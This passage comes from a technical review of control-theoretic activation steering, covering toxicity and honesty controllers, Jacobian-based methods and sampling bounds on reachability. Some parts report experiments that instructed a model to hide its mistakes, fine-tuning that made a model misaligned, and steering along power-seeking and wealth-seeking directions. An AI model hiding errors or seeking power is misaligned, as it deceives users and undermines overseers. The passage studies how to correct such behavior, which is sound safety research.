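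Both K(k) and v(k) are fixed in advance, so their product is a fixed vector. The method therefore amounts to steering along a direction corrected for the later layers, with a strength proportional to the measured shortfall. Unlike capping, it has no region where the input is zero. If the target is 5 and an activation projects to 7, the method pushes it back down, even though it may have been safe.

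Computing Jacobians for every prompt would be too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues reuse one set of matrices for all prompts. They justify this with the Jacobian similarity scores described earlier. Those scores were lowest in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and followed a similar pattern in Qwen and Llama models.

These scores compare only each layer's strongest output directions, not the inputs that produce them. Suppose one layer keeps the first entry of a push and discards the second, while another discards the first entry and moves the second into its place. This pair scores 1, but a push along the first entry passes through only one of the layers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for reusing the matrices than it seems.

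The error bound adds up three contributions at each layer:

‖δ(k+1)‖ ≤ ‖A(k) − K(k)‖ ‖δ(k)‖ + ‖ε(k)‖ + ½L(k)‖δ(k)‖²

The first term is what remains of the old deviation after the layer and the controller have acted on it. The second, ε(k), is the mismatch from using mean activations as the reference, and L(k) measures how sharply the layer curves away from its linearization. If half of the old deviation remains, ε(k) is 0.1 and L(k) is 0.2, a deviation of 1 shrinks to at most 0.7. For a deviation of 10, the bound is 15.1, which does not rule out growth. In this example, the bound guarantees shrinkage only for deviations between about 0.2 and 4.8.

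The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. But this was an easy test to pass, because Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature from the largest errors they observed in such runs. The proof also assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference. Activation-LQR corrects only the shortfall along the steering direction, so the bound does not strictly cover it.

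Skifstad and colleagues compared how well three methods reduce toxicity: Activation-LQR, the PID method of Nguyen and colleagues, and a PID controller that measures its error during each forward pass. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the text in parentheses.

| Model | Unsteered | PID, error computed in advance | PID, measured error | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
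| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 (8.9) | 1.50 (12.7) | 0.04 (192) | 0.04 (11.9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (9.0) | 0.86 (8.2) | 0.80 (11.7) | 0.18 (12.3) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (9.0) | 0.34 (12.7) | 0.66 (376) | 0.12 (22.4) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.7) | 0.70 (7.6) | 0.66 (8.1) | 0.12 (8.4) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.3) | 0.96 (7.9) | 0.20 (8.8) | 0.14 (9.9) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.3) | 3.52 (9.0) | 0.60 (8.2) | 0.12 (9.0) |
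| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 (7.7) | not tested | 2.32 (6.7) | 1.12 (7.9) |

The PID controller that measures the error reduced toxicity much more than the precomputed version in Gemma-2-9B and in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the precomputed version had no effect. The difference was small in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The two PID methods also use different targets, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of measurement. In two of the small models, the measuring controller raised perplexity so much that the text was probably unusable. Activation-LQR reduced toxicity at least as much in those models and raised perplexity far less, which is further evidence that accounting for later layers helps.

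Activation-LQR raised perplexity in every model in the table, most in Qwen-2.5-3B. It reduced toxicity by a factor of five in the largest model, compared with at least 23 in the others. Skifstad and colleagues had limited computing power for tests at that size, so poorer tuning may partly explain the smaller reduction. Steering against toxicity changed MMLU accuracy little in the models with up to 32 billion parameters.

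Steering for truthfulness had larger side effects. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Activation-LQR raised the score for truthful and informative answers from 55 to 85 in Qwen-2.5-32B, but MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. The measuring PID controller reached 79 and lost about half as much accuracy. In Llama-3-8B, Activation-LQR raised the score from 46 to 64 without lowering MMLU accuracy, but the PID controller did about as well (63), so the Jacobians added little there.

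The engineer still has to set the penalties and the target by trial and error. Skifstad and colleagues list sensitivity to these choices as a limitation, along with the memory needed to compute the Jacobians.

### Target projections in open-ended text

A controller can do little damage in a short continuation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, from April 2026, compared fixed steering with steering that responds to the model's measured state in longer answers and conversations. The researchers instructed Llama-3.3-70B either to hide a mistake in its work or to be dismissive of a user in emotional difficulty. They tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering at one layer.

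A classifier supplied the steering direction and a threshold m. Fixed steering added the same vector to every token. Target steering acted only on activations that projected below m, and moved all of them to a single target. Mirror steering also acted only below m, but its push was proportional to the shortfall:

push = 2α(m − p)

where p is the projection. With α = 1, it reflects the activation to the other side of the threshold. If m is 5, an activation at 3 moves to 7, and one at 4.9 moves to 5.1.

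The settings that worked best went far beyond the threshold. For honesty, the best α for mirror steering was 4, which would move an activation from 3 to 19, whereas capping would stop at 5. The best target for target steering was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, though that figure is based on whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do. Just crossing the classifier's boundary was evidently not enough to overcome the instruction.

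A judge model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100. The table shows these scores and the MMLU accuracy under the same steering.

| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82 | 25 | 88 | 82 |
| Fixed | 75 | 89 | 69 | 78 | 87 | 75 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

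For compassion, both methods that measure the activation had slightly less effect than fixed steering but preserved more ability. For honesty, target steering lowered MMLU scores more than fixed steering did. In Llama, activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, fell around or below the honesty threshold, so the controller classified them as dishonest and moved them to the distant target. Mirror steering did less harm because it makes only small changes to activations just below the threshold. Measuring the activation helps only if the threshold separates the cases that need correction from those that don't.

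On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, fixed steering restored honesty best, with a score of 80 compared with 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering. All three kept coherence above 90.

The measured methods had a clearer advantage in long conversations. In ten-turn emotional support conversations with Llama, fixed steering reduced coherence and raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response from about 4% to 18%. Mirror steering stayed stable on both measures. Fixed steering also moved activations about three times as far along the honesty direction as the measured methods did, and the gap was much larger along the compassion direction.

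These results come from steering both the prompt and the response. When the researchers steered only the response in Llama, honesty reached 38 to 42. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model begins to write. A controller that starts at the first generated token may therefore act too late, however accurately it measures the model's state. Measuring the state takes little compute, and none of the methods slowed the model noticeably in a test that generated one response at a time.

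### Safe projections and unsafe text

LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's score stays within a set limit, but the probe can misjudge the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that the guarantee would extend to the output only if the probe were correct for every activation the model can reach. That condition is especially hard to meet with a linear limit, which classifies everything on one side of a flat boundary as safe, including activations unlike any that natural text produces.

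In their experiments, tightening the limit steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even the strictest setting did not eliminate either. They could vary toxicity over a narrower range than sentiment, although the toxicity probes were more accurate (about 90%, compared with 80%). A probe's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how well steering along it controls the text.

The gap widened on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes to tell English from Spanish on sentences from news, travel guides and books, then used them to make models continue English text in Spanish. On text similar to the training sentences, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's continuations an average 91% probability of being Spanish. This fell to 82% for poems, 61% for parliamentary proceedings and 29% for computer code, although the limit on the probe's score applied in every case. The model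 often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese, which a probe trained only on English and Spanish hasn't been trained to tell from Spanish. Llama and Mistral did much better, at 89% and 93% even for code.

The honesty controllers left a similar gap in Llama-3.3-70B after the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions too. Target and mirror steering along the original honesty direction raised its score on an honesty benchmark from 46% to 79% and 75%, respectively, above the 56% it had scored before fine-tuning. But 24% and 21% of its answers to other questions were still misaligned, down from 41% without steering, while the model before fine-tuning had given no misaligned answers. The controllers had moved every activation they found on the dishonest side of the boundary to the honest side, but much of the misalignment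 did not depend on the activations' projection onto the honesty direction.

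## Where the linear assumptions fail

Linear estimates of where, how strongly and how long to steer make six assumptions. All of them fail somewhere in a real model. Some failures change the required strength by only a few percent, but others make the estimate useless.

### Small deviations

A Jacobian describes a layer's response exactly only for vanishingly small pushes. The error grows roughly with the square of the push, so doubling a push doubles the predicted effect and roughly quadruples the error. Suppose a readout changes by 0.5α − 0.02α² at steering strength α. The linear estimate is 0.5α. At a strength of 1 it is off by about 4%, but at 10 it predicts a change of 5 when the actual change is 3. For a target change of 2, it gives a strength of 4 when 5 is needed. If the response curves upward instead (0.5α + 0.02α²), a strength of about 3.5 is enough. The estimated strength can therefore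 be too low or too high, and the Jacobian alone can't be used to determine which.

The linear assumptions work better for small pushes. Nettasinghe and Joseph's predicted gains put the layers of GPT-2-large in almost the right order, and the error bound of Skifstad and colleagues held at every layer they tested.

But even a nearby target can require large deviations on the way there. In *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, Sun and Motter (2013) showed that the least-energy path between two neighboring states of a linear system can be very long if the engineer cannot push every component directly. Similarly, a driver moving forward has to stop and reverse to reach a point just one centimeter behind the car. In Sun and Motter's simulations of random 100-node networks with inputs at 15 nodes, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long.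 If the linear system only approximates a nonlinear one, such a path leaves the region where the approximation holds, and the plan fails.

The exception is a system that starts at a fixed point, where it would stay without input. From there, the closer the target is, the shorter the path. Steering has this advantage if the reference is the prompt's own unsteered run, because the deviation then starts at zero, but not if the reference is an average over other prompts.

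In the earlier example with two entries, each layer keeps the first entry and halves the second, and the engineer can push only along (1, 1). Suppose a prompt starts at a deviation of (1, 1) from the reference, and the engineer wants the same deviation three layers later. The least-energy inputs are −1, −0.25 and 1.25, which take the activation to (0, −0.5), then to (−0.25, −0.5), and then back to (1, 1). The path moves as far as 1.95 units from the target, even though the activation started there. If the engineer cares only about the first entry, no input is needed, because each layer already keeps it at 1. Long detours are therefore mainly a risk for plans that fix several readouts at once, including plans that try to protect other behavior.

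Sun and Motter also found that control can fail even when the system is linear. The calculation inverts the Gramian, and with few inputs the Gramian's smallest eigenvalues are so close to zero that rounding errors ruin the result. In their networks, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one when about a fifth of the nodes received input. More precise arithmetic barely helped. An engineer with one steering direction per layer should therefore target a few readouts rather than a whole activation. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) adds that engineers seldom use the least-energy input because it is fixed in advance and very sensitive to noise.

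One fix is to take small steps and compute a new linearization after each. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017), in *Locally Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, start from the set of states that a given amount of energy can reach, which is an ellipsoid centered on where the system would go without input. If the ellipsoid stays inside the region where the linearization is valid, so does the least-energy path to any target on it. The engineer moves to such a target and repeats the process from there. In one test on a two-variable system, their model set a parameter to 3 when the true value was 3.5. The stepwise method still reached its goal, while a path planned once in advance did not. However, a chain of valid steps may not exist, and a transformer allows only as many steps as it has layers.

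### What later layers do to a push

Setting the steering strength from the projection at the steered layer assumes that later layers pass the steering vector on unchanged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) found that the next layer often removes part of what a layer has just added. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors that neighboring layers add to the residual stream point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers farther apart do not show this opposition. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which include the middle layers where people usually steer.

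Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer really responds to the other by rescaling a layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer often supplied some of it, especially early in the model. They then used Jacobians to examine the 50 strongest components of a layer's contribution. The next layer's responses to these components clustered around −1, which cancels a component, and +0.5, which increases it by half. A steering vector made of one component of each kind, (1, 1), would become (0, 1.5) after a single layer.

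A layer can remove part of a steering push, and anyone who ignores this correction will steer too weakly. A Jacobian includes the correction, but only at the rate that applies to small pushes, and the correction starts to weaken once the previous layer's contribution more than doubles. Suppose a layer removes 80% of a push, up to a maximum of 8 units. A push of 10 leaves 2, so extrapolating from the Jacobian suggests that leaving 12 takes a push of 60, but a push of 20 is enough because the layer removes only 8.

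Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the correction may explain why steering sometimes needs extreme strengths, and they propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, but they tested neither idea. Power Steering and Activation-LQR already use Jacobians to adjust the push for later layers, which should favor pushes that persist through those layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph tested their least-energy schedules on GPT-2, where the correction was absent, so their success there is weaker evidence that the schedules would work in the other families.

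Over longer distances, the combined response of many layers can stay flat and then jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token and moved GPT-2-large's activation gradually from one to the other. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it hardly changed at first, switched abruptly partway through, and then stayed nearly constant. Each additional layer flattened these plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them.

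The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLP output, but remained when they froze attention. They also remained in a version of the model without layer normalization. The MLP Jacobians were largest at the boundary, so a Jacobian computed on a plateau underestimates how strongly the model responds near the boundary.

This is the same model in which linear gains worked almost perfectly for small pushes. Both results can hold because a function can be nearly straight close to an activation and still change abruptly farther away. Nettasinghe and Joseph's predictions improved with model size, while Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions become more sharply defined as models grow and train longer. Larger models may therefore be easier to linearize inside a region but harder across its edge.

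Gain is low on the plateau, so a linear estimate overstates the strength needed to reach a goal beyond the edge. It can also make a push that nearly reaches the edge look harmless when the goal is to stay on the plateau. The error is largest in early layers because more layers follow them, so ranking layers by local gain may underrate early layers as places for a large push.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a departure from linearity that no choice of Jacobian can repair. They turned activations toward mixtures of two concept directions and recorded the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount. If the later layers were linear, and the change were measured by its length, the pushes that just reach this amount would form an ellipse:

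(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1, with p = 2

Here a and b are the parts of the push along the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the pushes needed along each direction alone. The best-fitting p had a median of 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts and was about 2 for random directions. Rotating the concept directions toward random ones lowered p steadily toward 2. The main result held in all six models tested.

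With p above 2, a push that mixes two directions has to be longer than a push along either one alone to have the same effect. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a linear model predicts. The measured p may be too low if the tested directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, which would raise the difference to at most 15%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as evidence that models correct errors while leaving individual features alone, but say that it could also come from broad basins of attraction.

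### Gramians for nonlinear systems

The controllability Gramian depends on linear equations, but engineers can build a similar matrix, the empirical Gramian, without them. They apply a set of test inputs to a simulation and average the responses. The result equals the ordinary Gramian in a linear system but has no firm theoretical basis in a nonlinear one.

*Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics* (Kashima, 2016) gives such a basis for one choice of test pushes. Let L(x) be half the least control energy needed to reach state x. Kashima weights each state in proportion to e^(−L(x)), so states that take less energy to reach count more, and defines the Gramian as the weighted average of xxᵀ. In a linear system that starts at zero, this is the ordinary Gramian.

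Computing L(x) for every state is infeasible in a large nonlinear system. Kashima proves that if random noise enters through the same channel as the control input, the energy is an expected value under noise, and the Gramian equals the average of xxᵀ over runs with noise but no control. A researcher can therefore estimate the Gramian by running the system many times, without computing derivatives or solving a control problem.

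For a language model, this would mean adding random noise along the chosen steering directions at every layer and measuring the covariance of the readouts. If the layers were linear, this covariance divided by the noise variance would equal the finite-horizon Gramian. Kashima's proof for nonlinear systems assumes continuous time, so it does not carry over exactly to a stack of layers.

The result also depends on how strong the noise is. In the map with two basins, weak noise never carries the state across the edge, so the Gramian describes only the basin where the state started. Strong noise spreads the runs over both basins. The Gramian then shows that the state can travel far, but a single matrix cannot show that the state needs pushing only until it crosses the edge. A noise-based Gramian should therefore use pushes about as large as those the engineer intends to apply, though even then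 it will not locate the edge.

### One direction for every activation

Steering with a fixed vector assumes that the same direction increases a behavior at every activation. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that activations lie on curved surfaces, so moving them in a straight line can make them unlike any the model normally produces. They trained neural networks to learn the shape of the activations for four concepts, then divided the length of the shortest path along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1 and differed between concepts.

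This ratio is weak evidence of curvature by itself. Raval and colleagues measured the straight-line distance in the network's compressed coordinates. If those coordinates are stretched relative to the activations, the ratio will differ from 1 even when the surface is flat.

Their steering results are a more direct test. Curveball steering maps an activation into a space built from second- or third-degree polynomials of its entries, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back. In the original space, the step is a curved path whose direction and length depend on the starting activation. The table compares curveball steering with a fixed difference-in-means vector. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the matching answer to a multiple-choice question, in percentage points. The other rows show the increase in a judge's score for written answers, out of 100.

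| Behavior | Phi-3.5-mini: fixed | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: fixed | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
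| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball steering beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. On written answers, it won three comparisons, tied one and lost four. The paper's claim that it consistently outperforms linear steering therefore holds only for multiple-choice questions. The largest models tested had about 4 billion parameters.

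Raval and colleagues also grouped the Llama activations for accepting correction into clusters and built a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the single vector for the whole set, which suggests that the fixed vector is a compromise between them. But this is the one multiple-choice case in which the fixed vector did better than the curved path, so different local directions do not guarantee that a curved path will help.

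If the best local direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the fixed vector, and only movement along the local direction matters, the fixed vector must be twice as long to have the same effect. An energy estimate based on the fixed vector is then four times the true minimum. Using an average gain makes the shift too large for some prompts and too small for others. For example, if the gain is 1.5 for half of the prompts and 0.5 for the other half, a strength of 2, chosen to shift the readout by 2, shifts it by 3 for the first half and by 1 for the second.

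### Squared length as the cost of a push

Control energy treats two pushes of equal length as equally costly, although one may hardly affect the text and the other may ruin it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure a push by how much it changes the model's predictions. If J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final activation, a small push δ changes the next-token probabilities by approximately

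½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

The change is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The matrix H describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction of the final activation. Let q be the direction at the steered layer that raises the target readout fastest. Among the pushes that change the readout by a given amount, the shortest is a multiple of q, and the one with the least total disturbance is a multiple of G⁻¹q.

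Suppose G is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, and q is (1, 0.5). The shortest push that raises the readout by 1 is (0.8, 0.4), which disturbs the predictions by 2.96. The least-disturbing push that raises the readout by the same amount is (0.31, 1.38), which disturbs them by only 1.38 but takes two and a half times the control energy. Choosing the push with the lower energy would therefore disturb the predictions more.

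In real models, G is far more uneven than in this example. In GPT-2 Small, its eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective number of directions that matter was only about 3 to 6 out of 4,096, although Wang and colleagues could examine only the 50 strongest directions in those models.

Wang and colleagues tested FishBack on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They used each method to raise the probability of the new form to the same level, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words changed. In the cleanest comparison, with the same procedure using squared length in place of G, the median ratio of its side effects to FishBack's was 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. For Contrastive Activation Addition, the median ratios were 1.4, 2.2 and 1.8.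 About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, FishBack's advantage over squared length was no longer statistically significant, and G was also less uneven there.

Squared length can overstate the damage from a long push in a direction that has little effect on the model, and understate the damage from a short push in a sensitive direction. An engineer who relies on it can also choose the wrong layer to steer. Suppose one layer has a gain of 3 and a disturbance of 0.09α², where α is the steering strength, while another has a gain of 1 and a disturbance of 0.005α². Shifting the readout by 3 takes a strength of 1 at the first layer and 3 at the second. The push at the second layer has nine times the squared length but causes half the disturbance (0.045 instead of 0.09). Squared length is still a reasonable way to compare small pushes along one direction at one layer.

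The formula for the disturbance is an approximation for small pushes, but the direction it gives may stay useful for larger ones. In an artificial model where Wang and colleagues could compute the best direction exactly, they tested pushes typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than their proof allows. The formula's direction still had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the best one. The proof's limit is cautious, so exceeding it by this much doesn't imply an equally large error in the approximation. For large changes in the real models, FishBack takes many small steps at one layer, as Klickstein and colleagues recommend for other systems. In the 8-billion-parameter models, this requires a few hundred partial forward passes per case, far too many to repeat for every token of a long response.

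### A fixed context

Treating earlier tokens as fixed is exact within one forward pass, but over a whole response, each token the model generates changes the system. A linear model of the average can then describe a state that never occurs. Suppose refusals project to 5 and compliant answers to 0, and steering raises the probability of refusal from 0.4 to 0.6. The average projection rises from 2 to 3. If the safe region starts at 3, the average is now just inside it, but 40% of responses still comply. A steering strength chosen to bring the average into the safe region is therefore too low if nearly every response has to be safe.

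A language model can also resist steering and recover while the steering is still being applied. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt at an answer in 7.4% of responses and ended with a better one in 3.8%. Recovery rates for the other models tested were below 1%. Even these low rates conflict with a linear model with constant input, which predicts that the steering effect will build up or hold steady. If language models also resist steering toward safety in this way, engineers may need to steer more strongly or for longer than they planned.

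In the conversations from *The Assistant Axis*, each new user message seemed to set the model's position largely afresh, so we can infer little about the next turn from persistence measured within one answer. Patrawala and colleagues found about one additional correction between neighboring layers for every 1,000 tokens of context. A gain measured on short prompts may therefore overestimate the gain in a long conversation, although nobody has measured how much of a steering vector these extra corrections remove.

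Estimates of how long steering must last can be too long if an early refusal shapes the rest of the answer, and too short if later messages undo the effect.

Feedback is the most general fix because it responds to a change even when the cause is unknown. Suppose an engineer believes the gain is 1 but it is 0.5. A fixed input leaves half of the shortfall. A controller that repeatedly measures and corrects the remaining error leaves a quarter after two corrections and about 6% after four, as long as the earlier corrections persist. If the true gain is above 2, however, each correction overshoots and leaves a larger error than before. That could happen near the edge of a plateau, where the response is much steeper than the Jacobian suggested.

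Correcting the activation may also come too late if the model has already written something harmful or wrong. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (Gupta and Kumar) addresses this problem for reasoning errors, which tend to compound as the model builds on them. The method monitors one layer for abrupt reversals in the activation's direction and also checks the model's uncertainty. When these signals indicate an error, it rolls back the cached keys and values to an earlier point and adds a steering vector before the model continues. This restores the context as well as the activation, which ordinary steering cannot do. It works only if the monitor detects the error and the system has not yet shown the text to the user.

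### One readout for safe behavior

The formulas for gain and energy describe how to move a readout, but moving it improves the behavior only if the steered direction causes the difference between good and bad answers. A direction can also separate the two because it reflects something that merely occurs alongside that difference, in which case steering along it does not help.

Liu found an apparent example in medical question answering, reported in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. After a long chain of reasoning, the model sometimes failed on questions that it answered correctly when sampled again. A linear classifier detected this failure from the activations with 71.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering on 1,273 cases, and none had a measurable effect. The result was the same in another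 model, Qwen2.5-7B.

A controllability calculation could have found a low-energy way to move the classifier's score without making the answers any less wrong. An accuracy of 71.6% is modest, so a better direction or a controller that adapts to each activation might still work. The result does show that an engineer should measure how much steering changes the behavior itself before using a readout to plan how strongly to steer.

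Even when a readout does control the intended behavior, steering along it can change related behaviors, and a plan based on that readout alone does not penalize those changes. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a push of 50 units along one would move a readout along the other by only about 0.8 units. The directions for related behaviors are not random, so the push may move their readouts further.

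Adding those behaviors as constraints can protect them, but it raises the minimum energy needed, sometimes steeply. It also brings back the long detours that Sun and Motter described, because the inputs have to cancel each other's side effects, and it protects only the behaviors that someone thought to measure. FishBack covers more behaviors than a short list of constraints because it limits changes to all unrelated next-token predictions. However, a small change to one prediction can still lead to a very different answer 50 tokens later.

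## Testing what steering can reach without a linear model

A researcher can avoid the linear assumptions by treating the model as a black box, applying many inputs, scoring the outputs, and recording which scores occur. *GenCtrl*, a January 2026 paper by researchers mostly at Apple, uses this method and specifies how many samples are enough.

### Reachability, controllability and calibration

*GenCtrl* treats a conversation as the system to control. The state is the text so far, each user message is an input, and one turn is one time step. A readout converts the model's latest response into an output score, such as its length or formality. An output is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of allowed inputs produces it. A set of outputs is controllable if every output in it is reachable from every opening. Calibration describes how closely the output follows the request.

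Suppose a user asks for sentences of 2, 5 and 8 words after two different openings.

| Requested length | Length produced after "Hello" | Length produced after "Hey" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

After "Hello", the model can reach all three lengths, but it never produces the one the user asked for. After "Hey", it is better calibrated, producing the requested length in two cases out of three, but it cannot reach a length of 2. Only 5 and 8 are controllable, because the model can reach them from both openings.

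If the dose-response curve for steering jumps up and down, safe behavior may still be reachable at some strength, but an engineer can't count on a slightly higher strength having a slightly larger effect.

### How many samples it takes

Text consists of discrete tokens, so a model may never produce a formality score of exactly 0.3, even if the steering strength varies continuously. *GenCtrl* therefore divides the range of scores into N bins and accepts an error of up to γ. It also ignores any bin that the sampled inputs reach with a probability below p.

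To estimate what is reachable from one opening, researchers draw inputs at random, run the conversation to a chosen turn, and record the score. They repeat this m times and count everything within γ of a recorded score as reachable. If

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate includes every bin that the inputs hit with probability p or more.

One run misses a bin of probability at least p with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent runs all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula. This kind of guarantee is called probably approximately correct because the estimate fails with probability at most δ and otherwise misses only bins of probability less than p.

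Formality scores run from 0 to 1, so with γ at 0.1, the bins are 0.1 wide and N is 10. With p and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives ln(0.005)/ln(0.95), or about 103.3, so 104 runs are enough. The researchers checked this figure on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the true distribution and repeating the procedure 200 times. The guarantee held, and about 40 runs would have been enough in that case.

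The proof requires independent runs, fixed distributions of inputs and openings, and scores within a bounded range. It assumes nothing about how the model works, and the number of runs does not depend on the number of turns.

To estimate what is controllable, researchers repeat the procedure from k random openings and keep only the outputs that appear in all k estimates. The paper's second formula is

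k ≥ ln(εδ_C) / ln(1 − α)

Here α is the share of openings that may fail, ε is the tolerated error, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it. With an α of 0.1, an ε of 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, *GenCtrl* uses 61 openings. All 61 estimates have to be right, so δ for each one drops to about 0.0003. This raises the number of runs per opening from 104 to 204, for a total of 12,444 conversations.

If more than 10% of openings can't reach an output, the chance that the output appears in all 61 estimates is at most 0.9⁶¹, or 0.16%. The method is much more likely to reject an output that most openings can reach. An output reachable from 95% of openings would appear in all 61 estimates only about 4% of the time. The paper states that its method has no false negatives, but this holds only for outputs reachable from every opening. A verdict of "not controllable" may therefore mean that only one of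 the 61 openings failed.

### Results for prompts

*GenCtrl* tested three small models on four simple writing tasks. In the formality task, the user asked for a story with a given level of formality. After each miss, the model received an automatic message with the level it had produced and the level requested, for up to five turns. The table shows how much of each range was controllable by the fifth turn when the first request included five examples.

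| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| An average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

No model was best at everything, and success at one task did not predict success at another. Without examples, no model could reach the full range of formality within five turns, and all of them tended to write too formally.

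SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number when asked for an even or odd one, yet it scored 0%. This is probably because every sampled opening must succeed, so a few bad ones are enough to rule out an output. In the formality task, however, full coverage is easier to reach than it sounds. Each score covers everything within 0.1 of it, so a model that could produce only 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole range.

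Some models also had high coverage but poor calibration. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, reached the full range of color saturation, but the saturation they produced had a correlation below 0.1 with what the user had requested. In the formality task, coverage increased with size across Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while calibration leveled off earlier. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

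The feedback messages helped in some conversations but not others. When a user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65% formality, it produced 12.27% and then, after one correction, 25.24%. When asked for 96.31%, it produced 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%, although the user said each time that the answer was too formal. Both 4-billion-parameter models also often overshot the target after a correction.

### Applying the method to steering

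*GenCtrl* lists activation steering as an input its method can handle, but all of its experiments used prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can reproduce exactly. A reachable set sampled with prompts therefore doesn't describe what steering can reach, even though different activations can lead to the same text.

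A steering version would draw the strength, layer and number of steered tokens at random, run the model on random prompts, and score the responses for safety. Its guarantee would cover only the distributions the researchers chose. Suppose they draw strengths evenly between 0 and 10, and only those between 4 and 4.1 produce a coherent refusal. That interval gets 1% of draws, so 104 runs would miss it 35% of the time. Lowering p to 0.01 would fix this but take 528 runs. Some of the usable ranges described earlier are narrow enough to be missed this way.

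For complicated behavior, the paper recommends using only a few bins, such as safe and unsafe. With two bins and 95% confidence, 72 runs are enough to detect unsafe outputs that occur at least 5% of the time. Rarer unsafe outputs take more runs to detect, about 3,700 for a rate of one in a thousand and about 3.7 million for one in a million.

The guarantee is also weak for unusual prompts. With an α of 0.1, an output can count as controllable even if one opening in ten can't reach it, and those openings may matter most for safety. A result for the fifth turn doesn't cover the fiftieth either. Researchers could test longer conversations with the same number of runs, but each run would take longer.

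### Searching for inputs instead of sampling them

Random inputs can miss an output that a carefully chosen input would produce. In earlier work on the control theory of prompting, Bhargava and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on what a prompt can do to one self-attention layer, then searched for short prompts that would produce particular tokens.

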